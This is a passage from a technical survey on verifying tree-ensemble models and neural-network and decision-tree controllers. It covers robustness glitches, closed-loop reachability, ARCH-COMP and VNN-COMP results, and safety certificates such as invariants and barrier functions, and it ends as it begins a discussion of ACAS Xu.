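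On boosting machines with 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 cases, taking 131 seconds on average with up to 17 parallel tasks. A method that repeatedly halves the input region finished at most nine cases within ten minutes. In a model that predicts whether a bank's clients will open a deposit account, changing only the client's age could change the prediction for 8% of the input space. In a credit model, the share was 0.04%. Testing tools found at most 1,930 such inputs for the credit model in an hour, while BoxQTE mapped the entire region of such inputs and drew almost a million examples from it in 32 seconds.

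Measuring by volume assumes that all inputs are equally likely, including combinations that never occur, so 8% of the input space may not correspond to 8% of clients. Measuring a violation's volume is also much harder than finding a violation. BoxQTE may have to compare every pair of boxes, and Zhao and colleagues name larger ensembles as the main open problem.

### Glitches

Robustness checks also flag correct changes of class, as with the near misses between vehicles. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a more suspicious pattern, in which the output jumps and then jumps back. A glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ in a single feature, with $x$ in the middle and an output at $x$ that is either below both others or above both. Its magnitude is

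$$\frac{\min\{|f(x) - f(x^-)|,\; |f(x) - f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+ - x^-|},$$

so large jumps over a short distance count most.

One of their examples is a model that estimates whether a breast tumour is malignant. As a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the estimated probability goes from 80% to 29% and back to 71%. Three oncologists confirmed this is an anomaly. However, all three points have a standard error of $-0.6$ for the cell radius, and a standard error cannot be negative. The search covers every combination of input values unless the user limits the ranges, so some of the glitches it finds will never occur in practice.

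Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. They also state that a glitch requires tests on the same feature in two different trees. This is wrong, because a single tree has a glitch if it outputs 1 for $x \le 0$, 0 for $0 < x \le 1$ and 1 for $x > 1$. The error does not affect their hardness proof, which needs only two different thresholds.

Their tool, Vikriti, makes three copies of Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer encoding, one for each point, and gives the result to Gurobi. The largest models had 1,000 trees. In one of these, with trees of depth 4, Vikriti found glitches in 249 of 357 features, proved that 106 had none above the chosen magnitude, and timed out on two. It took 216 seconds per feature on average. The deepest trees had depth 8, in ensembles of up to 302 trees. In the 302-tree model, which predicts machine failures,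 Vikriti found glitches in 11 of 16 features, taking about 13 minutes per feature. Finding the steepest glitch in a model was harder, and the search reached the 5,000-second limit on five of the 15 models.

Glitches are a narrower warning than robustness violations. A robustness verifier found 258 violations near 2,200 test points of one model. In 35 of them, the training data contained both classes nearby, so a change of class was expected. Vikriti found 34 glitches near the same number of points. But a correct model of a physical system can show the same pattern. If one of two vehicles on crossing paths drives faster, it may first pass behind the other, then hit it, then pass in front. A correct collision predictor would go from "safe" to "collision" and back as the speed increases, and the range of speeds that lead to a collision can be narrow.

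## Neural networks and decision trees as controllers: reachability over time

A controller acts repeatedly. It measures the state of the plant, computes a command, holds that command while the plant responds, and then measures again. Schilling (2023), in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, defines such a loop by three components: the plant's law of motion $f$, the control policy $C$ and the control period $\tau$. If $x(t)$ is the state and $\dot{x}(t)$ its rate of change, then

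$$u_k = C(x(k\tau)), \qquad \dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u_k) \quad \text{for } k\tau < t \le (k+1)\tau.$$

A verifier starts from a set of initial states and computes, period by period, a set that contains every state the loop can reach. If none of these sets intersects the unsafe region, the loop is safe for the periods computed. Proving safety without a time limit requires other methods.

### Why one safe step is not enough

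Suppose the state is a single number $x$, which should stay near zero, and each period changes it to $x' = x + u$. The policy $u = -2.5x$ always pushes $x$ towards zero, and an open-loop verifier could prove this for every input. But the closed loop computes $x' = -1.5x$, so a state of 1 becomes $-1.5$, then 2.25, and the overshoot grows without limit. Detecting this requires analyzing the policy together with the plant.

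The obvious way to compute reachable states over time is to alternate between two existing tools. A network verifier turns the set of states into a set of commands, and a plant analyser turns both sets into the next set of states. This is sound but can be very imprecise. Take the policy $u = -0.5x$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and the plant $x' = x + u$. The commands lie in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If the plant analyser receives only these two intervals, it must include the case $x = 1$, $u = 0.5$, and it returns $[-1.5, 1.5]$. But the policy always pairs $x = 1$ with $u = -0.5$. In general $x' = 0.5x$, so the true set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

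The error compounds because each period starts from the previous period's enlarged set. After ten periods, the independent treatment gives about $[-58, 58]$ while the true states lie within 0.001 of zero, so the analysis makes a strongly stable loop look unstable.

Star sets avoid the problem by describing states and commands with the same weights. If $x = \alpha$ with $\alpha$ in $[-1, 1]$, then $u = -0.5\alpha$ and $x + u = 0.5\alpha$.

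### NNV's closed-loop algorithm

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, built this idea into NNV. For a linear plant $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$ and a ReLU controller, the algorithm starts each period with a star of states $\{c + V\alpha : P\alpha \le q\}$. It runs the exact star method on the controller, which splits the star at unstable neurons and produces several stars of commands $\{\tilde{c}_j + \tilde{V}_j\alpha : P_j\alpha \le q_j\}$. The constraints $P_j\alpha \le q_j$ pick out exactly those states that lead to the $j$-th star of commands. The next states are therefore

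$$\{\, (Ac + B\tilde{c}_j) + (AV + B\tilde{V}_j)\alpha \;:\; P_j\alpha \le q_j \,\},$$

with one such star for each $j$. There is no approximation anywhere, so the result is the exact reachable set at the sampling times.

The drawback is that the stars multiply. If every star splits into two each period, 50 periods produce about $10^{15}$ stars. NNV's approximate scheme therefore encloses all the stars in the smallest axis-aligned box at the end of each period and continues from that box. This preserves the link between state and command within a period but drops the links between the state variables from one period to the next. How much this matters depends on the plant. If the plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per period, every state returns to its starting point after eight periods, but redrawing the box each period makes it 16 times as wide.

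(The pseudocode for the closed-loop algorithm has an error. It empties the list of next states each time it moves on to another star, so only the last star's successors survive. The approximate scheme has a single star per period and is unaffected, but an exact analysis that followed the printed version could miss unsafe states.)

Nonlinear plants do not map stars to stars, so NNV uses CORA for them. CORA divides the control period into smaller time steps, approximates the plant by a linear system in each step, and enlarges the result to cover the approximation error. It represents sets as zonotopes, which are also stars, so NNV can pass the last one directly to the controller. Tran and colleagues do not describe how to carry the shared weights through CORA, so this version presumably treats states and commands as separate sets.

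### Emergency braking

Their main case study is a car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead and brakes. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in the driving simulator CARLA. The network has two inputs, the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU neurons. The plant is simple:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - v_k/15, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k/15,$$

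with 15 control periods per second. The controller outputs a braking force, though, and the plant needs an acceleration $a$. A second network of 80 neurons converts one into the other, and it needs the speed as well as the force.

That second network makes the link especially important. An analysis that keeps separate sets has to combine every braking force with every speed, including pairs the controller never produces. With polyhedra or intervals, the reachable sets became too large to be useful after two periods. With stars, even the approximate scheme had almost no error for the first 45 periods. It analyzed 50 periods in 104 seconds, compared with 831 seconds for the exact scheme.

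The safety property requires the time to collision to always exceed the time needed to stop the car under full braking. NNV proved this for 60 periods (four seconds), with initial distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from a similar state, the car took 128 periods to stop, 1.9 metres from the obstacle, so the proof covers less than half of the manoeuvre. It shows that full braking would still prevent a crash at the end of the four seconds, but not that the controller will brake hard enough after that.

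Tran and colleagues also looked for the highest safe speed at each distance, raising the speed until NNV could no longer prove safety. The highest speed it could prove safe was 4 metres per second for obstacles 10 to 20 metres away and 26 metres per second for obstacles 90 to 100 metres away. They describe this as the entire region in which safety is guaranteed. Since the search stopped the first time NNV returned "uncertain", the controller may also be safe at higher speeds.

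### Adaptive cruise control

The second case study has become a standard test. A car follows another car in the same lane, and the lead car suddenly brakes. Each car obeys

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = \gamma, \qquad \dot{\gamma} = -2\gamma + 2a - \mu v^2,$$

where $x$ is position, $v$ speed, $\gamma$ acceleration, $a$ the commanded acceleration and $\mu = 0.0001$ a friction coefficient. The follower's command comes from a neural network every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, or 50 periods, the gap between the cars must satisfy

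$$x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}}.$$

In the 2019 study, Tran and colleagues trained four networks to replace a conventional controller. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres at 32 to 32.2 metres per second and brakes with $a = -2$. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The researchers divided the lead car's starting positions into ten two-metre slices.

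| Hidden layers × neurons | Slices proved safe | Slices uncertain | Time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 1 | 210 to 265 s |
| 5 × 20 | 10 | 0 | 289 to 360 s |
| 7 × 20 | 7 | 3 | 393 to 598 s |
| 10 × 20 | 5 | 5 | 1,762 to 3,852 s |

The table shows which networks are easy to analyse, so it does not support their claim that the 5 × 20 network is the safest. In random simulations, none of the four networks produced a violation until the lead car started closer than 70 metres, so the "uncertain" results for the larger networks probably come from over-approximation.

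The property is also much weaker than it looks, because a controller that did nothing would satisfy it. If the follower held its speed, the gap would shrink in the worst case from 79 metres to about 67 in five seconds, while the required distance would be 52. To violate the property, the follower would have to accelerate at about 0.9 metres per second squared for the whole five seconds.

The version in *NNV*, published in 2020, is more demanding. The lead car brakes with $a = -5$ and starts 59 to 62 metres ahead, at 20 to 30 metres per second. If the follower kept a constant speed, it would now end up at most 11 metres behind. *NNV* tests the 5 × 20 network with the approximate scheme, dividing the lead car's initial speeds from 24 to 30 metres per second into six ranges. With a linear plant ($\mu = 0$), the tool proved safety in the three ranges above 27 metres per second, taking just under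 ten seconds for each. It found violations in the three ranges below, taking 18 to 19 seconds for each. With the nonlinear plant, it found violations in all six ranges, taking 278 to 372 seconds for each.

The paper calls this surprising and attributes it to the friction term, which was missing from the model used in training. This explanation is doubtful. At 30 metres per second, friction this weak slows a car by about 0.045 metres per second squared, which shortens the distance it travels in five seconds by roughly half a metre. Friction also slows the faster follower more than the lead car, so for the same commands it would widen the gap slightly. Either the network reacts very strongly to tiny changes in its inputs, or the two experiments differed in some other way. Still, a closed-loop proof applies to a particular model of the plant, and a small change in the model can invalidate it.

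### Carrying the link through a nonlinear plant

Most current tools describe the state as a polynomial function of the initial state. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. If functions of the state also bound the network's command, the tool can substitute the state's polynomial into those functions and preserve most of the dependence between the state and the command.

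In the one-line loop, suppose the network is only approximately $-0.5x$ and the verifier has shown that $u$ lies between $-0.5x - 0.1$ and $-0.5x + 0.1$. Adding $x$ gives a next state between $0.5x - 0.1$ and $0.5x + 0.1$, so for $x \in [-1, 1]$ the range is $[-0.6, 0.6]$. Treating $x$ and $u$ as separate intervals would give the much wider range $[-1.6, 1.6]$.

The link between state and command can still be lost in the remainder. If the state has a remainder of $\pm r$, it contributes $\pm 0.5r$ to the command. Ordinary interval arithmetic adds the two although they should partly cancel, so the new remainder is $1.5r + 0.1$, which grows to about 11 after ten periods. Some implementations therefore keep remainders in symbolic form. Splitting the initial set also helps, since smaller sets start with smaller errors.

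A polynomial zonotope is also a polynomial image, but of variables that each range over $[-1, 1]$. It can give an error its own variable, so that later steps can cancel the error. In the example, the error then becomes $0.5r + 0.1$ and never exceeds 0.2. However, every period adds variables, and a tool has to merge some of them occasionally, which again loses part of the link.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four current tools handle this:

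- CORA now uses polynomial zonotopes for networks and integrates them with its analysis of the plant. It first tries random simulations and, if one violates the property, confirms the violation with a sound calculation.
- CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, bounds the network between linear functions and combines these symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. It also splits the initial set and analyses the parts in parallel.
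- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between the two every period and may lose some of the link each time.
- immrax, from Georgia Tech, tracks how the bounds of a box or polytope move over time, using CROWN's linear bounds on the network. This takes a single simulated trajectory of a larger system, which makes it very fast.

Unlike the others, immrax models the network as updating its command continuously instead of holding it for a period, so its results do not transfer to a controller that runs at fixed intervals.

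### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. In 2026, the four tools ran on the same server on 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers. The table leaves out the aircraft advisor benchmark, which is discussed below. A dash means that the results list no attempt.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
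|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Oscillating cart, ReLU | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 66 s | – |
| Oscillating cart, tanh | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.04 s |
| Oscillating cart, sigmoid | proved, 4.7 s | proved, 7.1 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.04 s |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s | – |
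| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s | refuted, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | refuted, 0.4 s | – |
| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s | – |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s | refuted, 0.9 s |
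| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, standard | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown | – |
| Robot navigation, robust | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |
| Pole on a cart | proved for smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

(CROWN-Reach's results call the last problem "Balancing", which is presumably the same one.)

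The cruise control problem is the same one used in 2019, with the 5 × 20 network. NNV took about 51 minutes in total for the ten slices that year. JuliaReach now verifies the whole range in half a second, although on different hardware.

immrax disagrees with the other tools on the single pendulum because it assumes continuous feedback. Its simulation from one corner of the initial set does not reach the required angles in time. For attitude control, the report contradicts itself, since the table marks immrax's result as a refutation and the text says that immrax verified the property.

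Training can make a network much easier to verify. The two navigation networks have the same architecture, but the standard one was trained on single points and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 parts for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one.

Two problems remain largely unsolved. In the cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so small errors can accumulate over 500 periods, and the final angle must be within 0.001 radians of upright. CORA succeeded only after each side of the initial set was reduced to 40% of its length, which leaves under 3% of the set's volume. In the docking problem, a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the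 limit's nonlinear form, but the narrow margin is probably at least as important. The fastest initial states move at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the closest initial position is 0.403. JuliaReach could prove the property once the initial velocities were halved.

The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. It uses nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to produce an advisory every second for the pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending towards it at one of four speeds, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. Because the pilot may respond with different accelerations, the tools analysed two fixed strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the worst.

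| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | refuted |
| 25.5 | refuted | refuted |
| 28.5 | refuted | refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and each took less than half a second. But the refutations in the last two rows are not evidence about the networks, because no advice could have prevented them. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second comes within 99.5 feet of it after two seconds, even if it immediately accelerates upwards at $g/3$, the most the benchmark allows. The property also ignores horizontal separation, although the aircraft are still 23 seconds apart horizontally at that point, so a refutation can come from a fault in the specification rather than in the controller.

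*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmarks and hardware as the 2026 edition, and the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in both years. The main difference was in JuliaReach's speed. New Taylor-model libraries cut its time on the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 and on the ReLU cart from 232 seconds to 66. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It proved the cruise control property in 27 seconds, and the single pendulum property in 99 seconds after splitting the initial set into 1,400 regions. Its sets were too loose to verify the unicycle, attitude control and quadrotor benchmarks.

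The benchmark networks are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. Open-loop verifiers handle much larger networks. The plant is often harder to analyze than the network, and errors in its analysis feed back into the network at every control period.

### Decision trees in the loop

A decision tree divides the state space into boxes and gives the same command to every state in a box. The closed loop is therefore a switched system, in which the plant follows one of finitely many fixed laws and can switch to another at each sampling time. Within a box, the command does not depend on the state, so reachability analysis loses no precision by treating the two separately.

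Suppose the tree in the earlier one-line loop outputs $0.5$ if $x \le 0$ and $-0.5$ otherwise. Starting from $[-1, 1]$, the verifier splits the interval at zero. The left half moves right to $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and the right half moves left to $(-0.5, 0.5]$. Their union is the exact reachable set, whereas treating states and commands as independent would again give $[-1.5, 1.5]$.

Tree controllers are difficult to analyze over time because their thresholds can split the set of reachable states into pieces. Two almost identical states on either side of a threshold can receive opposite commands and then move apart. Each piece may split again in the next period, so a tree with $L$ leaves can produce up to $L^k$ pieces after $k$ periods. In the example, a verifier can drop the second piece because it lies inside the first, but one piece does not always contain another.

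A decision tree with three leaves can balance a pole on a cart. The slides for *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) give an example. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most $-0.014$ radians or its angular velocity is at most $-0.201$ radians per second, and right otherwise. It makes this choice 50 times per second.

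An earlier paper, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), trained trees to imitate neural-network policies and translated the first ten steps of the cart-pole loop into logical constraints for a solver. The method relied on several approximations and checked the system's state only at the sampling times. Such a check would miss a vehicle that briefly leaves its safety corridor between two samples.

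Schilling and colleagues close this gap with an algorithm that sends the current set of states down the tree and splits it wherever a test divides it, much as VoTE does with boxes. At each leaf, the algorithm computes a Taylor model of the plant under that leaf's command. It evaluates this model over the whole control period to get all states in between, which it checks for safety, and at the end of the period to get the starting set for the next one.

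Cutting a Taylor model exactly along a threshold is hard, so the implementation first replaces the set with its bounding box. This makes the split easy but loses the links between state variables, much as NNV's approximate scheme does. Schilling and colleagues still verified several classical control problems and a quadrotor that must follow a path within a corridor.

They also proved that closed-loop verification is computationally hard. One pass through the leaves of a single tree decides local robustness in open loop, but verifying the tree in closed loop over a bounded time is PSPACE-complete, even when the plant's motion depends only on the command. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP. Without a time bound, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance. Intuitively, the state can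 serve as a computer's memory and the tree as its program.

### What average performance hides

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) returns to discrete time and extends the reach of the analysis. Its verifier represents states as boxes or zonotopes. Tree thresholds split a box exactly into smaller boxes, but a plant that mixes the state variables turns a box into another shape. Zonotopes handle such mixing well but generally can't be split exactly at a threshold. The verifier also drops any set that lies inside another set reached by the same command.

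The experiments show why testing is a poor guide to safety here. In the cart-pole task, a policy earns one point for each step it keeps the pole up and the cart on the track, up to 500. König and colleagues selected six tree policies with nearly perfect average scores. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. For another policy, 12 out of 100 million random starting states led to a failure before step 200, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. All six policies were provably safe for the ten steps that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had considered.

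A failed proof can also help improve the policy. VESPA traces each unsafe set back several steps, starts further training from the resulting region, and then verifies the new policy. On a task where an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, none of the 12 original policies was provably successful from every starting position. After at most five rounds, VESPA produced a complete proof over 200 steps in 53 of 60 runs. Ordinary retraining with the same verifier did so in 46, so most of the success came from repeated training and verification, with a smaller benefit from the counterexamples.

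The cart-pole results were more modest. The average number of provably safe steps rose from 64 to at least 93, but no policy reached 200, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average score also fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest the score fell because the additional training stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

### Tree ensembles as controllers

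An ensemble also gives one constant command per equivalence class, so the same approach works in principle. The obstacle is the number of classes, although a small set of states crosses only a few thresholds in any one period and so falls into only a few classes. König and colleagues leave ensembles to future work.

Researchers in automated planning have verified tree-ensemble policies in closed loops, but with integer rather than continuous states. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) group states by which conditions from a chosen list they satisfy. They then use Veritas, the best-first search tool for ensembles, to determine which groups the policy can move between. Grouping adds transitions that no actual state makes, so the method over-approximates what the policy can do.

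*Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) avoids this approximation. The ensemble scores each possible action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Like VoTE, the program narrows a box of states as it goes through the trees, and it can stop as soon as all remaining leaf combinations lead to the same action. It stores the boxes for each action in a binary decision diagram, which can represent a huge set of states. Starting from the initial states, it repeatedly computes all successors under the policy until it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states.

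The program worked best when it computed the policy's choices only for states that the search had reached, because most of the ensemble's equivalence classes are never needed. On the standard benchmarks, it verified more policies than predicate abstraction and took less time. It needs every variable to be a bounded integer and every update to be a linear formula. An engineer would therefore have to discretise the model of a vehicle or power grid first, and a proof for the discretised model would not automatically hold for the continuous one.

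## Safety for all time: invariants, certificates and backward analysis

Schubert and Höller's search can end in a proof without a time limit because bounded integers allow only finitely many states, so the search eventually runs out of new ones. With continuous states, a forward analysis normally stops after a fixed number of periods, and its result does not extend to the next one. Take a plant that drifts away from zero, $x' = 1.5x + u$, and a small ReLU controller that pushes back with a strength of at most 1:

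$$u = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x + 1) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

Between $-1$ and 1, $u = -x$ and the loop halves the state every period. Above 1, the controller is at its limit and $x' = 1.5x - 1$, which keeps $x = 2$ fixed and moves larger states farther from it. Below $-1$, the behavior is mirrored. Suppose that a period lasts one second and that $|x| \ge 3$ is unsafe. From 2.015, the state reaches 2.865 after ten seconds and 3.297 after eleven. A proof that the loop is safe for ten seconds from any state in $[-2.015, 2.015]$ would be correct, but the state could still become unsafe one second later.

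### Invariants, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Let $F(x) = g(x, f(x))$ be one full period of the loop, with network $f$ and plant $g$. A set $I$ proves safety for all time if it contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and satisfies

$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \in I.$$

Such a set is an invariant. The loop starts in it and no period leads out of it, so by induction the loop never becomes unsafe. In the example, let the initial states be $|x| \le 1.5$ and let $I = [-1.9, 1.9]$. One period maps $I$ onto $[-1.85, 1.85]$, which lies inside $I$, so the state stays in $I$ for every future period.

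The displayed condition is an ordinary input-output property of $F$, with $I$ as both the input region and the set of permitted outputs. Since $F$ is a ReLU network here, an open-loop verifier can check the condition directly. Separate intervals for state and command would again be too loose, giving an upper bound of $2.85 + 1 = 3.85$.

A barrier function $B$ describes the invariant by a formula instead of a list of boundaries. It must satisfy $B(x) \le 0$ on the initial states, $B(x) > 0$ on the unsafe states, and

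$$B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(F(x)) \le 0.$$

In the example, $B(x) = |x| - 1.9$ works, and two ReLU neurons can compute it. For continuous-time plants, the last condition instead constrains the rate at which $B$ changes along trajectories.

A Lyapunov function $V$ also proves that the state settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls in every period, meaning $V(F(x)) < V(x)$. With $V(x) = |x|$, the inequality holds whenever $0 < |x| < 2$. Every interval $[-c, c]$ with $c < 2$ is therefore an invariant, and since $F$ and $V$ are continuous, every state in it converges to zero.

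Finding the certificate is the hard part. The whole safe region $|x| < 3$ is not an invariant, because the loop takes $x = 2.8$ to $3.2$. A failed single-step query rules out only that candidate. The loop may still be safe, since it may never reach the violating state. Developers therefore often train a second network as the certificate and feed the verifier's counterexamples back into training.

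### Learned certificates in the 2026 competition

Two benchmarks in *VNN-COMP 2026* consist of such queries. One comes from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), whose networks approximate a value function. This function maps each state to the worst constraint violation that will ever follow from it under the best possible control. If a state's value is at most zero, the system can stay safe forever from that state. The verifier must show that, throughout the bounded state space, every state the certificate classes as safe satisfies the constraint and has a successor that is also classed as safe.

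The other benchmark, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, concerns a controller that stabilises a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 properties covers a random ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$ around the target. The rings exclude the target, where the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero, so no verifier could prove it with a margin.

| Tool | Safety certificates: proved / refuted, of 12 | Quadrotor stability: proved / refuted, of 80 |
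|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 / 6 | – |
| PyRAT | 5 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| CORA | 5 / 6 | – |
| NNV | 1 / 4 | 0 / 9 |
| SuperSimple | 0 / 6 | – |

(A dash means the competition report lists no results for that tool.) The safety benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning, which probably explains why exactly half of the properties hold. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of them, as expected when a single bound has to cover an input region that is the whole state space.

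The quadrotor problems are hard even though the network has only 275 parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Only two tools proved any of the properties, under a time limit that averaged less than half a minute per property. The benchmark suits α,β-CROWN because its developers trained the controller with their own kind of branch and bound, but Vibecheck did equally well without that advantage.

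In the quadrotor benchmark, the plant is another small ReLU network, trained to approximate the real equations of motion so that the verifier doesn't have to handle trigonometric functions. The 68 proofs apply to that approximation, and extending them to the quadrotor would require a bound on the approximation error and a certificate with enough slack to absorb it. Yang, Hu and colleagues, who verified certificates for all nine of their control tasks, also say that real applications must account for errors in learned plant models.

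In the one-dimensional loop, for $c$ between 1 and 2, the interval $[-c, c]$ stays invariant under an error of up to $1 - 0.5c$ per period. This slack is 0.05 for $c = 1.9$ and 0.25 for $c = 1.5$, so the smaller invariant is the better certificate. If the plant's true coefficient is 1.6 instead of 1.5, a state of 1.9 goes to 2.04 and then diverges, but $[-1.5, 1.5]$ is still invariant.

### Taking the specification from an existing proof

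For many plants, control engineers already know which commands are safe, so there is no need to learn a certificate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of safe commands in each state. An engineer proves that the envelope is safe for all time, and the proof comes with an invariant. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which can express programs that mix discrete decisions with differential equations. A tool then converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted commands. The network's command only has to satisfy this formula in every state of the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee then carries over to the loop with the network in it, including the times between control decisions.

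Their version of adaptive cruise control has a lead car at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $w$ the closing speed, $B$ the strongest braking and $T$ the control period. The invariant is $p > 0$ and $w^2 \le 2Bp$, which means that full braking would still prevent a crash. If the car brakes at rate $a$ for one period, it remains in the invariant provided that

$$(w - Ta)^2 < 2B\left(p - Tw + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2a\right).$$

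A second condition rules out contact in the middle of the period. With their values $B = 100$ and $T = 0.1$, a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25 lie within the invariant, and the inequality requires $a$ to be at least about 21.6. One of their networks made a wrong decision near this state, and the simulated car crashed. (The paper's formula for the loop gives the relative acceleration the opposite sign from its diagram and its conditions. The inequality here follows the conditions.)

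Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they cannot handle the squares and products directly. Teuber and colleagues enclose each nonlinear constraint between piecewise linear ones, divide the query into linear cases and pass these to nnenum. Each counterexample comes with the surrounding region in which the network is linear, so an exact solver can check it against the original constraint using few variables, which keeps the method complete. Grouping the cases by input region greatly reduces their number. For one aircraft query, naive expansion could produce up to 39 trillion cases, while their method produced 19,000.

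The network that crashed had four layers of 64 neurons and gave unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs. After two rounds of retraining, with more runs started in the unsafe regions, the verifier proved it safe for all time except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. The check took 124 seconds. Of four closed-loop tools, only NNV proved anything on this problem. It took 711 seconds to prove 0.009% of the states safe for 0.1 seconds. However, NNV analyses the plant itself, whereas the new method starts from an existing proof about the plant.

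A controller for steering an airship through gusty wind had run for 30,000 steps without a crash. A verifier found that the controller gives unsafe commands in large parts of its input space. These commands lead to a collision only under sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

The largest case study covers networks of 270 neurons each that advise pilots to climb or descend. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved the networks safe after two of the eight previous advisories they checked, "do not climb" and "do not descend". After the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of states with unsafe advice. In one example, the network reverses an instruction to climb, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later. These results leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and some of the unsafe regions may contain only states that never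 arise in flight. For intruders that climb or descend, they also found counterexamples in the two cases that were safe for level flight.

### Working backwards from a collision

Backward reachability, which needs neither a certificate nor an envelope, starts from the unsafe states, finds all states that lead into them within one period, and repeats. If it reaches an initial state, the loop is unsafe. If it runs out of predecessors first, the loop is safe for all time.

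In the one-dimensional example, states of 3 or more come from states of at least 2.667, which come from states of at least 2.444, and so on towards 2. The procedure finds every state that will eventually fail, but it never finishes, and proving that the initial states are safe still requires an invariant.

One way to avoid the endless repetition is to train a neural network to approximate a value function that represents the whole backward reachable set. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training the network and checking, over the entire domain, how closely it satisfies the differential equation that defines the true function. The certified error then gives one set that contains the backward reachable set and another that lies inside it.

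### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from mid-air collisions. They count a collision when the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation. An encounter begins with the intruder more than 60,760 feet away, outside the system's range.

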